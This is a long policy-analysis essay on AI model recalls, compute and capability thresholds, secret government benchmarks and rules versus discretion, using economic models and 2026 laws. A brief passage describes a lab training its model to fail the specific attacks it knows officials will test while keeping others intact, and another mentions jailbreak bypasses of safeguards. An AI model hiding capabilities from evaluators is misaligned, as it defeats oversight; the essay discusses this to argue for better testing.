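The discussion so far assumes that safer models are less likely to be recalled. Suppose instead that the government recalls half of all models regardless of safety and applies the known standard of 5 to the rest. A lab that meets the standard spends 5 and still loses 4 on average, for a total of 9, while a lab that makes no effort loses 8. Meeting the standard prevents a recall only half the time, so it is no longer worthwhile, even though the standard is clear. In this example, labs comply only if the government arbitrarily recalls fewer than 37.5% of models.

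A government that overlooks half of all unsafe models weakens the incentive just as much, because safety effort again reduces the lab's expected penalty by only 4. Calfee and Craswell point out that the incentive depends on how much more likely a careless firm is to be punished than a careful one. When that difference is 50 percentage points, a lab will spend 5 on safety only if the penalty exceeds 10.

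Raising the penalty is a poor remedy for arbitrary recalls, because it also falls on careful labs. If a recall cost the lab 12, the lab would meet the standard but still expect to lose 11 in total, so it would cancel any release worth less than 11.

Recalls can have this effect even if they aren't random. Labs that believe officials mainly target companies they dislike have more reason to spend money on lobbying than on safeguards. The evidence that politics drove the June recall is circumstantial, but labs will act on their beliefs about why it happened.

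### Reducing harm or avoiding attention

A lab can also lower its risk of a recall without making its model much safer. Suppose a recall would cost the lab 100, and it has 5 to spend. It could block the prompts most likely to alarm officials, which would cut the chance of a recall by 20 percentage points and the expected harm to the public by 1. Or it could repair deeper weaknesses, which would cut the chance of a recall by 10 percentage points and the expected harm by 20. The repairs are much better for the public, but the lab would rather block the prompts because that saves it 20 instead of 10. It would choose the repairs only if it had to pay for more than about 53% of the harm.

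This kind of diversion is easiest when labs know what will catch officials' attention, and after a recall they know at least one thing that has.

#### Fable 5's safeguards

Before the recall, Anthropic doubled the staff working on Fable 5's safeguards, its largest known investment in them. It had a commercial reason, since it considered Mythos 5 too dangerous for general sale. The extra staff came from other teams, so we can't tell from the doubling how much Anthropic's total safety spending rose.

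Anthropic designed its classifiers to block harmful requests, such as building a chain of software exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as looking for vulnerabilities. The classifiers also catch some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this band a "safety margin" and says that Fable 5's was much larger than in any of its earlier launches. A minor jailbreak gets the model to respond to a request inside the margin, while a more serious one unlocks harmful behaviour. Anthropic classes all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by June 30 as minor.

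During the recall, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The company says that in the other cases, the model's answers aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. But the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which Fable 5 then passes to an older model.

This was arguably useful caution. A request to find and fix flaws looks much the same whether it comes from the software's owner or from someone planning to attack it. A minor bypass can also be a warning of a serious one, and Mythos 5 could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model at the time. If Anthropic underestimates a bypass, the damage could be much greater than the inconvenience of getting an answer from a weaker model.

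But one can also argue that the work was misdirected. Less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, so an attacker blocked by the new classifier could switch to one of those. By Anthropic's account, CAISI already thought highly of the old safeguards. Meanwhile, the burden fell on programmers and defenders. Suppose 100 out of a million coding requests come from attackers, and a new classifier stops 99 of them but also flags 1% of the harmless requests. It would interrupt about 10,000 harmless requests, or roughly 100 for each attack request it stops.

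For this classifier, the second case seems stronger, although nearly all the evidence comes from Anthropic. The 99% figure measures success against a technique officials already knew about, and is little evidence of how well Fable 5 resists others. The classifier is also weak evidence that uncertainty makes labs overshoot, because Anthropic had spent two weeks working with the government on the report and was responding to a specific complaint instead of guessing at a standard. Labs that began refusing more requests without hearing from officials would be stronger evidence.

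### Who gains from a safer model

Labs have reasons to invest in safety even when no government threatens them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a lab that sells several competing businesses access to its AI model. The businesses might be travel agencies that use it for a chatbot. When the chatbot gives bad advice, the agencies lose money and reputation, so they will pay more for a safer model. The lab therefore gains from safety even if it bears none of those losses. The lab invests first, then bargains with each business over fees. The businesses can add their own safety training before they compete for customers.

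The businesses tend to invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each wants an advantage over the others. The lab, however, may invest too little. Suppose safety work would cost it 6 and be worth 10 to its customers. If the lab can capture only half of that benefit in higher fees, it gets back 5, less than the cost, so it doesn't do the work.

In Tsoy's model, accidents become rarer as safety training uses more data. A business that invests for itself brings the total to

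*k* = (*βbA*/*λ*)^(1/(1 + *β*)).

Here *b* is the cost of the accidents that more training could prevent, *A* measures how strongly costs affect the business's profit, *λ* is the price of each piece of training data, and *β* describes how quickly accidents fall as the data grow. If *β* is 1, the amount of safety training, *k*, is the square root of *bA*/*λ*, so accidents must cost four times as much for *k* to double. Larger fines therefore raise investment, but with diminishing effect. They also reduce profits, which may slow the adoption of AI. Minimum standards raise investment too, unless they are so strict that the lab leaves the market.

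Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out both recalls and catastrophic risks, the main reason governments might want to recall an AI model. Tsoy's reasoning still suggests how customers might respond to recalls. If recalls depend on safety, customers should pay more for models with strong safeguards, because those are less likely to be withdrawn suddenly. If recalls seem arbitrary, customers have more reason to pay for a backup supplier, which doesn't make any model safer.

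*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that minimum standards can instead reduce a lab's safety work. It considers a lab that builds a general model and a specialist company that adapts it. They share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product. If the government sets a safety floor for the specialist alone, the lab can do less safety work because it knows the specialist must make up the difference.

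When every cost and revenue parameter is 1 and the companies split revenue equally, each contributes 0.25 to safety without regulation, for a total of 0.5. If the government requires the specialist to reach 0.49, the lab contributes nothing and the specialist contributes the full 0.49. Safety falls slightly, the lab's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.245, and the specialist's profit falls almost to zero. Minimum requirements for both companies can work much better. If the lab must reach 0.5 and the specialist must raise the total to 1, safety is double the unregulated level and each company earns 0.25. They wouldn't do this without the rules because neither could trust the other to do its share.

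These results assume that everyone knows the floors and that the penalties for missing them are strict. Tsoy doesn't find the backfiring effect, and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of safety costs, competition and bargaining. A recall like the one in June is also less likely to backfire in this way, because the lab itself loses the model and so can't leave its share of the work to its customers.

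Defenders can also reduce harm if they get a model before attackers do. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a bank and an attacker who both search for unknown flaws in the bank's software. The bank repairs the flaws it finds, but the attacker needs to find only one. Early access gives the bank time to make repairs, and liability for harm determines how hard the bank works during that time.

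Making the bank liable for all the harm isn't always best. A bank that is liable for more of the harm repairs more, but the attacker expects this and hurries, so the bank's extra spending can exceed the reduction in harm. The longer the bank has before the attacker gets access, the stronger the case for full liability. But a long delay keeps the model from everyone else, so a shorter head start with only partial liability can be better.

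Gans's policy results apply when the bank starts with few flaws, and the liability in Gans's model affects the bank's behaviour, not an AI lab's. The results are still relevant to recalls because a recall can interrupt defenders' head start, as the June order did for the cyber defenders using Mythos 5. Defenders who expect such interruptions may be less willing to build their work around a lab's model. Staging a release would then improve safety less.

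### When the threat of a recall works

Unlike a fine, a recall works even against a lab with little money. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists limited assets among the reasons frontier labs may spend too little on safety, along with the race for market share and the benefit rivals get from a lab's safety research. But in a recall, a lab can lose only what the model is worth to it. If a catastrophe would do society far more harm than that, even a certain recall would not make the lab take enough care.

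Short of that limit, the threat of a recall should raise safety spending when labs have a fair idea of the standard and can meet it for less than a recall would cost. Moderate doubt about the standard may lead them to do more. The threat diverts spending when officials react mainly to what they happen to hear about. It discourages spending when labs have little idea what the standard will be, or when careful labs have their models recalled nearly as often as careless ones.

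In December 2026, diversion seems the most likely problem for leading labs. They have little reason to give up on safety, because they know that officials worry about hacking and they can afford large safety teams. But they also know that a demonstration can get a model withdrawn even if it gives attackers nothing new. A smaller lab with an equally capable model and less contact with officials would be more likely to decide that the safety it can buy isn't worth the money.

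## Do published thresholds give better incentives?

Labs invest in safety more sensibly when they have a fair idea of what officials want, so a published threshold should be an improvement on June's letter to Anthropic. But the thresholds now in law are of limited help, because they determine which labs must test models, publish safety plans or report incidents, and not when a government will withdraw a model.

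### Rules and standards

Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) compares two ways of writing laws. A rule, such as a 55 mph speed limit, tells people what the law requires before they act. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, leaves a court to decide afterwards what counts as excessive. Rules take more work to write, because someone has to study the problem in advance. Standards take more work to follow and enforce, because drivers have to guess how a court will rule and the court has to decide each case separately.

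Rules therefore suit situations that are common and similar. Suppose a rule on AI recalls costs 100 to write and 1 to apply to each release, while a standard costs 10 to write and 7 to apply. The rule is cheaper once it covers more than 15 releases. We should count releases rather than recalls, which are rare, because every lab planning a launch has to work out what the law means for its model, even if the government never intervenes.

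But AI models don't stay similar for long. If new techniques make the rule obsolete after ten releases, it will have cost 110, compared with 80 for the standard.

A standard can also become more like a rule over time, as officials explain their decisions and labs learn from them. Other labs could learn little from the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, because it was private and didn't give the facts behind the decision.

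### Where the lines are

The main thresholds are based on how many operations, such as single additions and multiplications, a developer uses to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as how many people use them.

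Providers of models with systemic risk must test them for weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Providers of other general-purpose models have lighter duties, such as adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its compute threshold ten times higher. It covers developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that lawmakers raised the revenue threshold from $100 million in response to the bill's opponents.

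All developers above the compute threshold must publish a report with each new frontier model. The report must include the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). The larger companies must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

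New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Gluck (2026) explains in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that late amendments brought the act closer to California's law. The amendments also dropped a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

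| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it | Duties below it | Power to recall a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations, as a presumption | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | Yes |
| SB 53 | 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish reports on models, report critical incidents within 15 days, and for large companies publish and follow a framework | None | No specific power |
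| RAISE Act, from 2027 | The same two lines | Similar, but with incident reports within 72 hours | None | No specific power |

California's current law sets no substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release, as Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. A lab can therefore comply fully with SB 53 without learning anything about what would get its model recalled. That could change because the state's November recommendations include baseline safety standards and a power to order emergency shutdowns (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

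### Recalls under the AI Act

The EU has the clearest example of a recall power under published rules. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties themselves. It doesn't appear to have recalled a model so far. An ordinary case would go through four steps:

1. The Commission asks the provider for documents. The European Commission's *Article 91*, from its online text of the Act, requires it to state the legal basis, purpose and deadline.
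2. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, evaluates the model. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it can do this if the documents don't settle whether the provider is complying, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from a panel of scientists. The Commission can demand access to the model and its source code, and bring in independent experts.
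3. The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the case.
4. The Commission requests a measure. The European Commission's *Article 93* allows it to ask the provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

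Providers also have a right to be heard. The Act's preamble gives them the same procedural rights as companies covered by the EU's market surveillance regulation (reproduced in Springlex, 2024). That regulation requires officials to state their exact grounds, explain how to appeal, and give the company at least ten working days to respond before they act. In urgent cases officials can act first, but they must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the decision.

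Under this procedure, Anthropic would have known the government's reasons on June 12 and could have spent the next ten working days, until June 26, working on a repair. Its customers would still have had Fable 5 during that time, but so would any attackers who knew about the flaw. The procedure includes an exception for urgent cases because of this risk, and American officials would probably have used it, since they saw the flaw as a threat to national security.

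The grounds for a recall are much vaguer than the procedure. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it. The clause on recalls has no such condition of its own, so the only explicit test is that a recall must be "necessary and appropriate". The clause doesn't specify how serious a flaw must be or how long a recall can last. It also isn't limited to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, so a lab can't rule out a recall by staying below that threshold. EU courts can strike down a disproportionate measure, but only after the Commission has imposed it.

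In Kaplow's terms, the EU uses a rule to decide which models get the closest supervision and a standard to decide which ones to recall. A lab in Europe can predict the procedure fairly well, but it is much less able to predict what would trigger a recall.

### Staying just below a line

A published threshold gives firms a reason to stay below it. In France, a firm that hired its fiftieth employee had to set up a works council and share profits, among many other new duties. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2012 that the country had 2.4 times as many companies with 49 employees as with 50. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen estimated in 2016 that the rules cost firms the same amount as a 2.3% tax on labour.

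Some of these firms may have been larger than they claimed. Nila Ceci-Renaud and Paul-Antoine Chevalier found in 2010 that the drop at 50 employees was much smaller in payroll records than in tax filings.

How much labs cluster just below the threshold depends on the costs of crossing it. Suppose the duties above the threshold cost a lab 5, and each extra 10% of training compute adds 2 to the model's value. A lab that would otherwise exceed the threshold by less than 25% does better by stopping just short of it. If crossing the threshold also brought an average loss of 30 from recalls, a lab would stop short unless it wanted to exceed the threshold by more than 175%. Reporting duties like California's cost a frontier lab little and should cause little clustering, but an unpredictable recall power that applied only above the threshold might cause a lot.

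Labs could also dispute how to count compute. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) ask whether a lab should count a failed training run that it had to restart, or the compute used to generate synthetic training data. The Commission's guidelines count much of the compute used for synthetic data, while SB 53 doesn't mention it, so a model's official total could be higher in the EU than in California. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect regulators to respond by auditing labs' training practices, which would take up scarce staff without improving safety.

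Firms may also change their products in ways that officials didn't intend. Japan set easier fuel-economy targets for heavier cars, and Koichiro Ito and James Sallee estimated that about a tenth of cars gained weight as a result, by 110 kilograms on average. AI labs can improve a model without adding training compute by giving it longer to work on each answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe how OpenAI did this with o1 in 2024. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and would almost certainly have stayed under a threshold of 10^26 operations. OpenAI had good commercial reasons to build models this way, but a law based only on training compute would give labs another reason to do so.

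### Why compute has become a worse measure

Lawmakers chose training compute because it used to be a fair, though always rough, guide to how capable a model would be. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that no research had shown models trained with more than 10^26 operations to be especially likely to cause catastrophes.

Anthropic has now shown that training compute has become a less reliable guide to capability. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it used under 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) cites a clarification on Twitter that this figure includes post-training. A reply to that post points out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since Kaplan's claim covers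 only "most" of the models.

SB 53 therefore has a gap. A company becomes a frontier developer by training one model above the line, but it must publish a report only for models above the line. Anthropic could release a model below the line that advanced the frontier and have no duty under SB 53 to report on it. The lower European line should cover more of these models, but it also covers many that are no longer remarkable. The research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025.

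The problem gets worse as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds a year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, and will soon fall below the European threshold as well.

Kaplan's figures are also weak evidence against clustering. If Anthropic had been trying to avoid California's law, its models should have been just below 10^26, but according to the passage that backslashN quotes, many used "considerably less". However, the figures cover only one company, which hasn't published a figure for each model.

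Governments can update a threshold, but frequent updates make it less predictable. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends that they be able to change what a threshold measures as well as its number. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold without a new law. California's lawmakers removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definitions, so the state's technology department can only recommend changes each year, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. California's threshold is therefore more likely to go out of date, while the EU's is more likely to change after a lab has planned a model.

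Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before post-training, could replace compute as the basis for thresholds. Kaplan discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for labs to adopt common limits based partly on this measure and pass each one only once they can monitor their models well enough. Better algorithms lower a model's loss even if its compute stays the same, so loss captures progress that a compute threshold misses. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn much of their skill at coding and science. Kaplan thinks other measures would have to make up for three drawbacks of basing limits on loss.

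### Compute, capability or company size

Governments could base the threshold on what a model can do or on the size of the company that made it, and each option has a different weakness.

| Trigger | Can a lab tell in advance if it is covered? | How could a lab avoid it? | How well does it fit the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, if the law says what counts | Stop below the line, dispute the count, or improve the model in other ways | Poorly, and worse each year |
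| Measured capability | Not until it has tested the model | Test late or without much effort | Well, if the tests are good |
| Company size | Yes, from its accounts | Split the company or move spending elsewhere | Fairly well for today's leaders, badly for a small lab with a dangerous model |

A capability threshold targets what governments are worried about, but it can discourage testing in the same way as the threat of a recall, because a lab that finds a dangerous ability takes on extra duties. With a compute threshold, the lab's duties don't depend on its test results, so they give it no reason to avoid testing. A government that uses a capability threshold can reduce this problem by requiring the test or running it itself, though a lab may still be able to make a required test easier to pass.

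Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the threshold on the company instead, using measures such as its annual spending on AI research. The law could then cover all of a lab's risky activities, including models it never releases and how it protects its secrets. Regulators also wouldn't have to revise a technical definition whenever training methods change. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that American law already regulates banks and insurers this way because their products also change quickly.

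A threshold based on company size might miss a small company that builds something dangerous, especially if training keeps getting cheaper. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller developers may need further legislation. The measure of size also matters. California's heavier duties apply only above a revenue threshold, so they exempt a new lab with billions from investors and nothing to sell. A test based on research spending would cover that lab.

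For ongoing duties such as publishing a safety plan, company size looks like the best of the three, perhaps with a capability test to cover small labs with capable models. Company size is little use for deciding on recalls, because a large company may have one dangerous model and ten harmless ones. A recall rule would have to be based on the model, and probably on how serious a particular flaw is.

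### When the line is secret

The US government has reportedly set a threshold for reviewing frontier models and classified it. Secrecy prevents labs from keeping their models just below the threshold, and it avoids revealing to attackers which abilities the government considers dangerous. But a secret threshold gives labs little of the certainty that is the main benefit of a rule.

Labs can still learn roughly where a secret threshold is from officials' decisions. Suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 0 to 100 on a scale of hacking ability. If officials review a lab's model that scores 60 and decline to review one that scores 40, the lab knows that the threshold is between the two. A new competitor still has to plan for the whole range. A secret threshold is therefore more predictable for established labs than for new ones, and established labs could then cluster below it after all.

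Outsiders also can't check whether officials apply a secret threshold equally to every lab, or whether they have changed it. If officials can change the threshold at will, labs will find it hard to distinguish from discretion.

### What published thresholds change for labs

Thresholds based on compute or size should make labs more willing to disclose bad news, because a candid report doesn't change whether the law covers them. SB 53 also makes some disclosure compulsory. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks while giving government bodies the power to check companies' claims.

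But a poorly chosen threshold can exclude events that officials want to hear about. SB 53 requires companies to report "critical safety incidents", most of which involve injury or catastrophic harm. Pho (2026) recounts in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the Hugging Face hack fell outside this duty. The law was therefore predictable in that case but didn't produce a report.

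The AI Act gives labs a clear reason to test, because providers of models above its threshold have to evaluate them. SB 53 requires large companies to describe and follow their own methods, and California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. This may lead companies to promise less, or to make vaguer promises, to lower their risk of a fine.

Published thresholds seem to have had little effect on where labs release their models. The AI Act applies to any model on the EU market, so a lab can't avoid it by moving its headquarters, and GovAI's study of release dates found no strong evidence that the Act had delayed models. But the study ended in May 2026, before the Commission could enforce the rules on general-purpose models.

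For safety spending, the theory supports a published standard of care more than a published threshold. A lab that knows its model is above 10^26 operations still doesn't know how good its safeguards have to be. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice comes closer to a standard of care, because it describes steps a provider can take to show it is meeting its duties. Even so, a lab that follows the code has no guarantee against a recall.

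Nobody appears to have measured whether any of these laws has changed how much labs test or spend on safety. A researcher could compare similar models just above and just below 10^26 operations, but most labs don't publish how much compute they use. Researchers would also learn little about recalls from this comparison, since neither American law contains a specific recall power and the European power is only four months old.

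## When does unpredictability help?

A lab that knows exactly what officials will check can prepare for that and neglect everything else. Some unpredictability about what officials will check can therefore make labs safer. Unpredictability about how officials will respond to a given finding is much harder to defend, and their response was the main surprise in June 2026.

### Hiding what is on the test

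Labs can game published criteria, for example by keeping a model just below a compute threshold. Some American law schools did something similar when they cut their full-time enrolment to raise their median test scores, which counted towards a published ranking. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace the case for keeping criteria secret back at least to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole subject if they didn't know which part the examiners would choose.

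But secrecy can also reduce effort. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares exams to catching speeding drivers. If police announce which roads they will patrol, drivers slow down there and speed everywhere else. If police keep the roads secret, drivers slow down everywhere when the chance of a fine is high enough. Otherwise they speed everywhere, even on the patrolled roads.

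Suppose a lab could protect its model against 50 kinds of misuse. Officials can check ten of them, and each failed check costs the lab 100. If officials keep secret which ten they will check, each kind has a 20% chance of being checked, so protecting against it saves the lab 20 on average.

| Cost of each protection | Protections if the list is public | Protections if the list is secret |
|---|---|---|
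| 15 | 10 | 50 |
| 25 | 10 | 0 |

Lazear concludes that people who find learning difficult should know exactly what the test requires, while a vaguer standard works better for more able people. A secret list might therefore suit a large lab but lead a small one to give up, as a very uncertain safety standard can. Officials could prevent this by raising the penalty. If it were 150 for each failed check, even the lab with costs of 25 would protect against everything.

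Ederer and his co-authors study a worker who has two tasks and finds one easier. The employer wants both done but doesn't know which task the worker prefers. If pay follows a simple published formula, the worker concentrates on the easier task, and offering a choice of formulas doesn't fully solve the problem. The employer can instead commit to choosing at random between two formulas, each of which favours one task. A worker who dislikes risk then does some of both, because either formula might be chosen.

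In the simplest version, the employer pays only for the task that chance selects. The gap between the worker's efforts on the two tasks is then

ln *λ* / (*rβ*)

where *λ* is how many times as costly the harder task is, *r* measures the worker's dislike of risk, and *β* is the pay for each unit of work. If *λ* is 1.25 and *β* is 1, a worker with an *r* of 4 puts 0.23 units of effort into the easier task and 0.17 into the harder one. With an *r* of 1, the split is 0.32 to 0.10. With an *r* of 0.5, the worker ignores the harder task, and secrecy has achieved nothing.

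Ederer and colleagues find that a published formula is better than a secret one if the employer knows which task the worker prefers, if the worker doesn't mind risk much, or if the employer has little need for the worker to balance effort across tasks. Under secrecy, the employer must also pay the worker more to accept the extra risk.

Frontier labs meet two of these conditions for secrecy. They know better than officials which dangers are easy to fix, and the public wants protection against several dangers at once. Well-funded labs may not dislike risk enough to meet another. The government doesn't have to compensate labs for bearing risk, so it has less reason than an employer to limit that risk.

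American policy isn't designed to encourage balance across risks either. The classified tests cover cyber abilities, so labs know which area will be tested, but not the specific questions or the pass mark. This could make them more thorough about hacking, but it gives them no extra reason to address other risks, such as biological weapons.

The same model also gives an argument for discretion. If the employer chooses the formula after seeing the results, it will pick the cheaper one, so the task the worker favoured is less likely to be the one that pays well. This balances the worker's efforts even better than a random choice. However, in the model the worker knows both formulas in advance, and the employer cares only about output and pay. An official who can impose any penalty and may care which lab is involved has much more freedom.

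### The government's own option

Regulators can't list every danger in advance because nobody has thought of some of them yet. In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) argues that regulators therefore have a real option of their own, which is to act now or keep their authority in reserve until they know more. Gibson and Tang similarly treat AI regulation as an investment that a government can delay, expand, revise or abandon, but they still favour erring on the side of caution, given how severe the harm could be.

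Suppose two dangers are equally likely, and a government has time to write a rule against only one. The right rule would prevent harm of 100, and either rule would cost 20. A rule written now has a 50% chance of being the right one, so it is worth 50 − 20 = 30 on average. If the government waits six months to learn which danger is real, its rule is worth 100 − 20 = 80, minus any harm that occurs in the meantime. It should wait if it expects that harm to be less than 50.

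Winter and Bullock (2026) make this argument most fully in *Radical Optionality*. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on preparing for it. Their proposals include reporting requirements, whistleblower protection, model evaluations and better hiring. They also want agencies, rather than legislatures, to define which models a law covers, so that the definition can keep up with the technology. They cite as a cautionary example SB 1047, a vetoed 2024 California bill that would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

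Most of these proposals would improve officials' information without making their reactions harder to predict, so they are not a defence of sudden recalls. Winter and Bullock deliberately left out wider emergency powers, and cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as an example of the danger of such powers. In their view, the government appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish a domestic company for its position in a contract negotiation. They concede that a government might need these powers in a real emergency. Their essay was published in April, and Bullock (2026) restated its main argument in July, after the recall.

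A government's option to intervene can also expire. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) assesses 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and rates the development and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 chips or more, but running it takes only a few, and a government would struggle to prove to other countries that it had deleted every copy.

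This is a strong argument for acting early, but not for discretion. Barnett wants to keep the option of banning training above a stated amount of compute, which is a rule. The argument applies less to hosted models, because a lab can switch them off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. It applies most to published weights, which the White House framework exempts.

### The case for secret benchmarks

A published test of hacking ability could help attackers work out which exploits the government can and can't detect. Hickok (2026) acknowledges this advantage of secrecy in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* before criticising the order.

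A published test could also help a lab hide what its model can do. Suppose a model can carry out 100 kinds of attack, and officials test ten. If the lab knows which ten, it can train the model to fail those and leave the other 90 intact. If officials draw the ten at random and keep them secret, a lab that had removed 90 of the 100 would have only a 33% chance of passing, so it would have to remove nearly all of them to be confident of a pass.

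This is a good reason to hide the questions, but the case for hiding the pass mark is weaker because attackers learn little from it without knowing the tasks. Neither argument justifies hiding who makes the decision or how a lab can challenge it, yet the White House has kept even its unclassified framework private.

Secret questions also go stale as labs take the test repeatedly, so officials have to keep writing new ones.

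Hickok objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog. Hickok also objects that secret decisions are hard to contest. By contrast, officials who approve drugs or regulate vehicle safety rely on some combination of published criteria, public comment and records that outsiders can eventually review.

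Independent results would make a secret test easier to trust, but CAISI reportedly had to pause its public reports in June. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public shouldn't have to accept high-stakes AI outputs entirely on "institutional faith". The same argument could apply to officials' secret assessments of AI models.

### What the option costs

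When a government keeps its options open, labs bear part of the cost. Rinehart favours waiting but admits that, for companies that deploy the technology, a regulator's option "shows up on their ledgers as regulatory uncertainty". In the example of the two dangers, if waiting allows harm of 10, it is worth 70, which is 40 more than acting now. But if the uncertainty leads labs to hold back products worth more than 40 to the public, the government should have acted immediately.

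Unlike a financial option, which its owner can always ignore, a government's option to intervene can be worth less than nothing, because labs react to what they expect the government to do. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that even well-informed officials who want what is best for society can get worse results by always choosing the best policy for the current situation than by being bound by a rule. Economists call this problem time inconsistency.

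Their simplest example is a flood plain where nobody should build houses. If the government could commit to never building dams there, people would live elsewhere. But people know that the government will want to protect any houses that exist, so they build there anyway, and the government then builds the dams.

A promise not to recall a model can fail in the same way. Suppose a government promises a lab that it won't recall a model if the lab reports every flaw it finds after release.

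| Outcome | Society's gain | Lab's gain |
|---|---|---|
| The lab reports a flaw and the government keeps its promise | 50 | 20 |
| The lab reports a flaw and the government recalls the model | 60 | −40 |
| The lab releases the model and reports nothing | 30 | 15 |

Once officials have the report, society gets 60 if they recall the model and 50 if they don't. The lab therefore expects them to break their promise not to recall the model, so it reports nothing and society gets only 30. If officials could not break the promise, the lab would report the flaw and society would get 50. The power to recall this model therefore leaves society 20 worse off, even though officials never use it.

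A government that deals with the same labs for years may keep such promises to protect its reputation. But today's officials can't be sure their successors will keep them. Kydland and Prescott point out that nothing makes future policymakers consider how their choices affect what people expect now. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls, so it didn't even promise Anthropic that much.

Binding promises have drawbacks too. If a flaw were so dangerous that a recall was worth 600 to society instead of 60, a promise never to recall the model would be reckless. But as the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains, a rule can require different responses to different circumstances, provided officials specify them in advance. No rule can specify a response to a danger that nobody has imagined, however, so some discretion is unavoidable.

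### Favouritism

Secrecy and discretion both make it easier for officials to favour some companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that only big companies have read the White House's rules and that open-source developers were largely left out. New labs with closed models have more to lose from this than open-source developers, whose models the framework exempts.

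Hickok warns that the order lets the administration make "winners and losers". There is little public evidence that officials have used the review process this way, but labs would have more reason to lobby if they even suspected it.

### Random inspections and random penalties

Drug testing in sport is unpredictable in a useful way. Athletes don't know when testers will arrive, but they know which drugs are banned and roughly how long a suspension will last, so an athlete who takes none of those drugs has little to fear. The system would work much worse if everyone knew the testing dates and officials decided each punishment as they went along.

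The same distinction applies to labs. Suppose careful labs have only minor flaws and careless labs have serious ones.

| Policy | Average loss for a careful lab | Average loss for a careless lab | Value of being careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials inspect 20% of models and charge 5 for a minor flaw or 100 for a serious one | 1 | 20 | 19 |
| Officials inspect every model and charge 100 for one flaw in five, however serious | 20 | 20 | 0 |
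| Officials inspect every model and charge 100 for 1% of minor flaws and 20% of serious ones | 1 | 20 | 19 |

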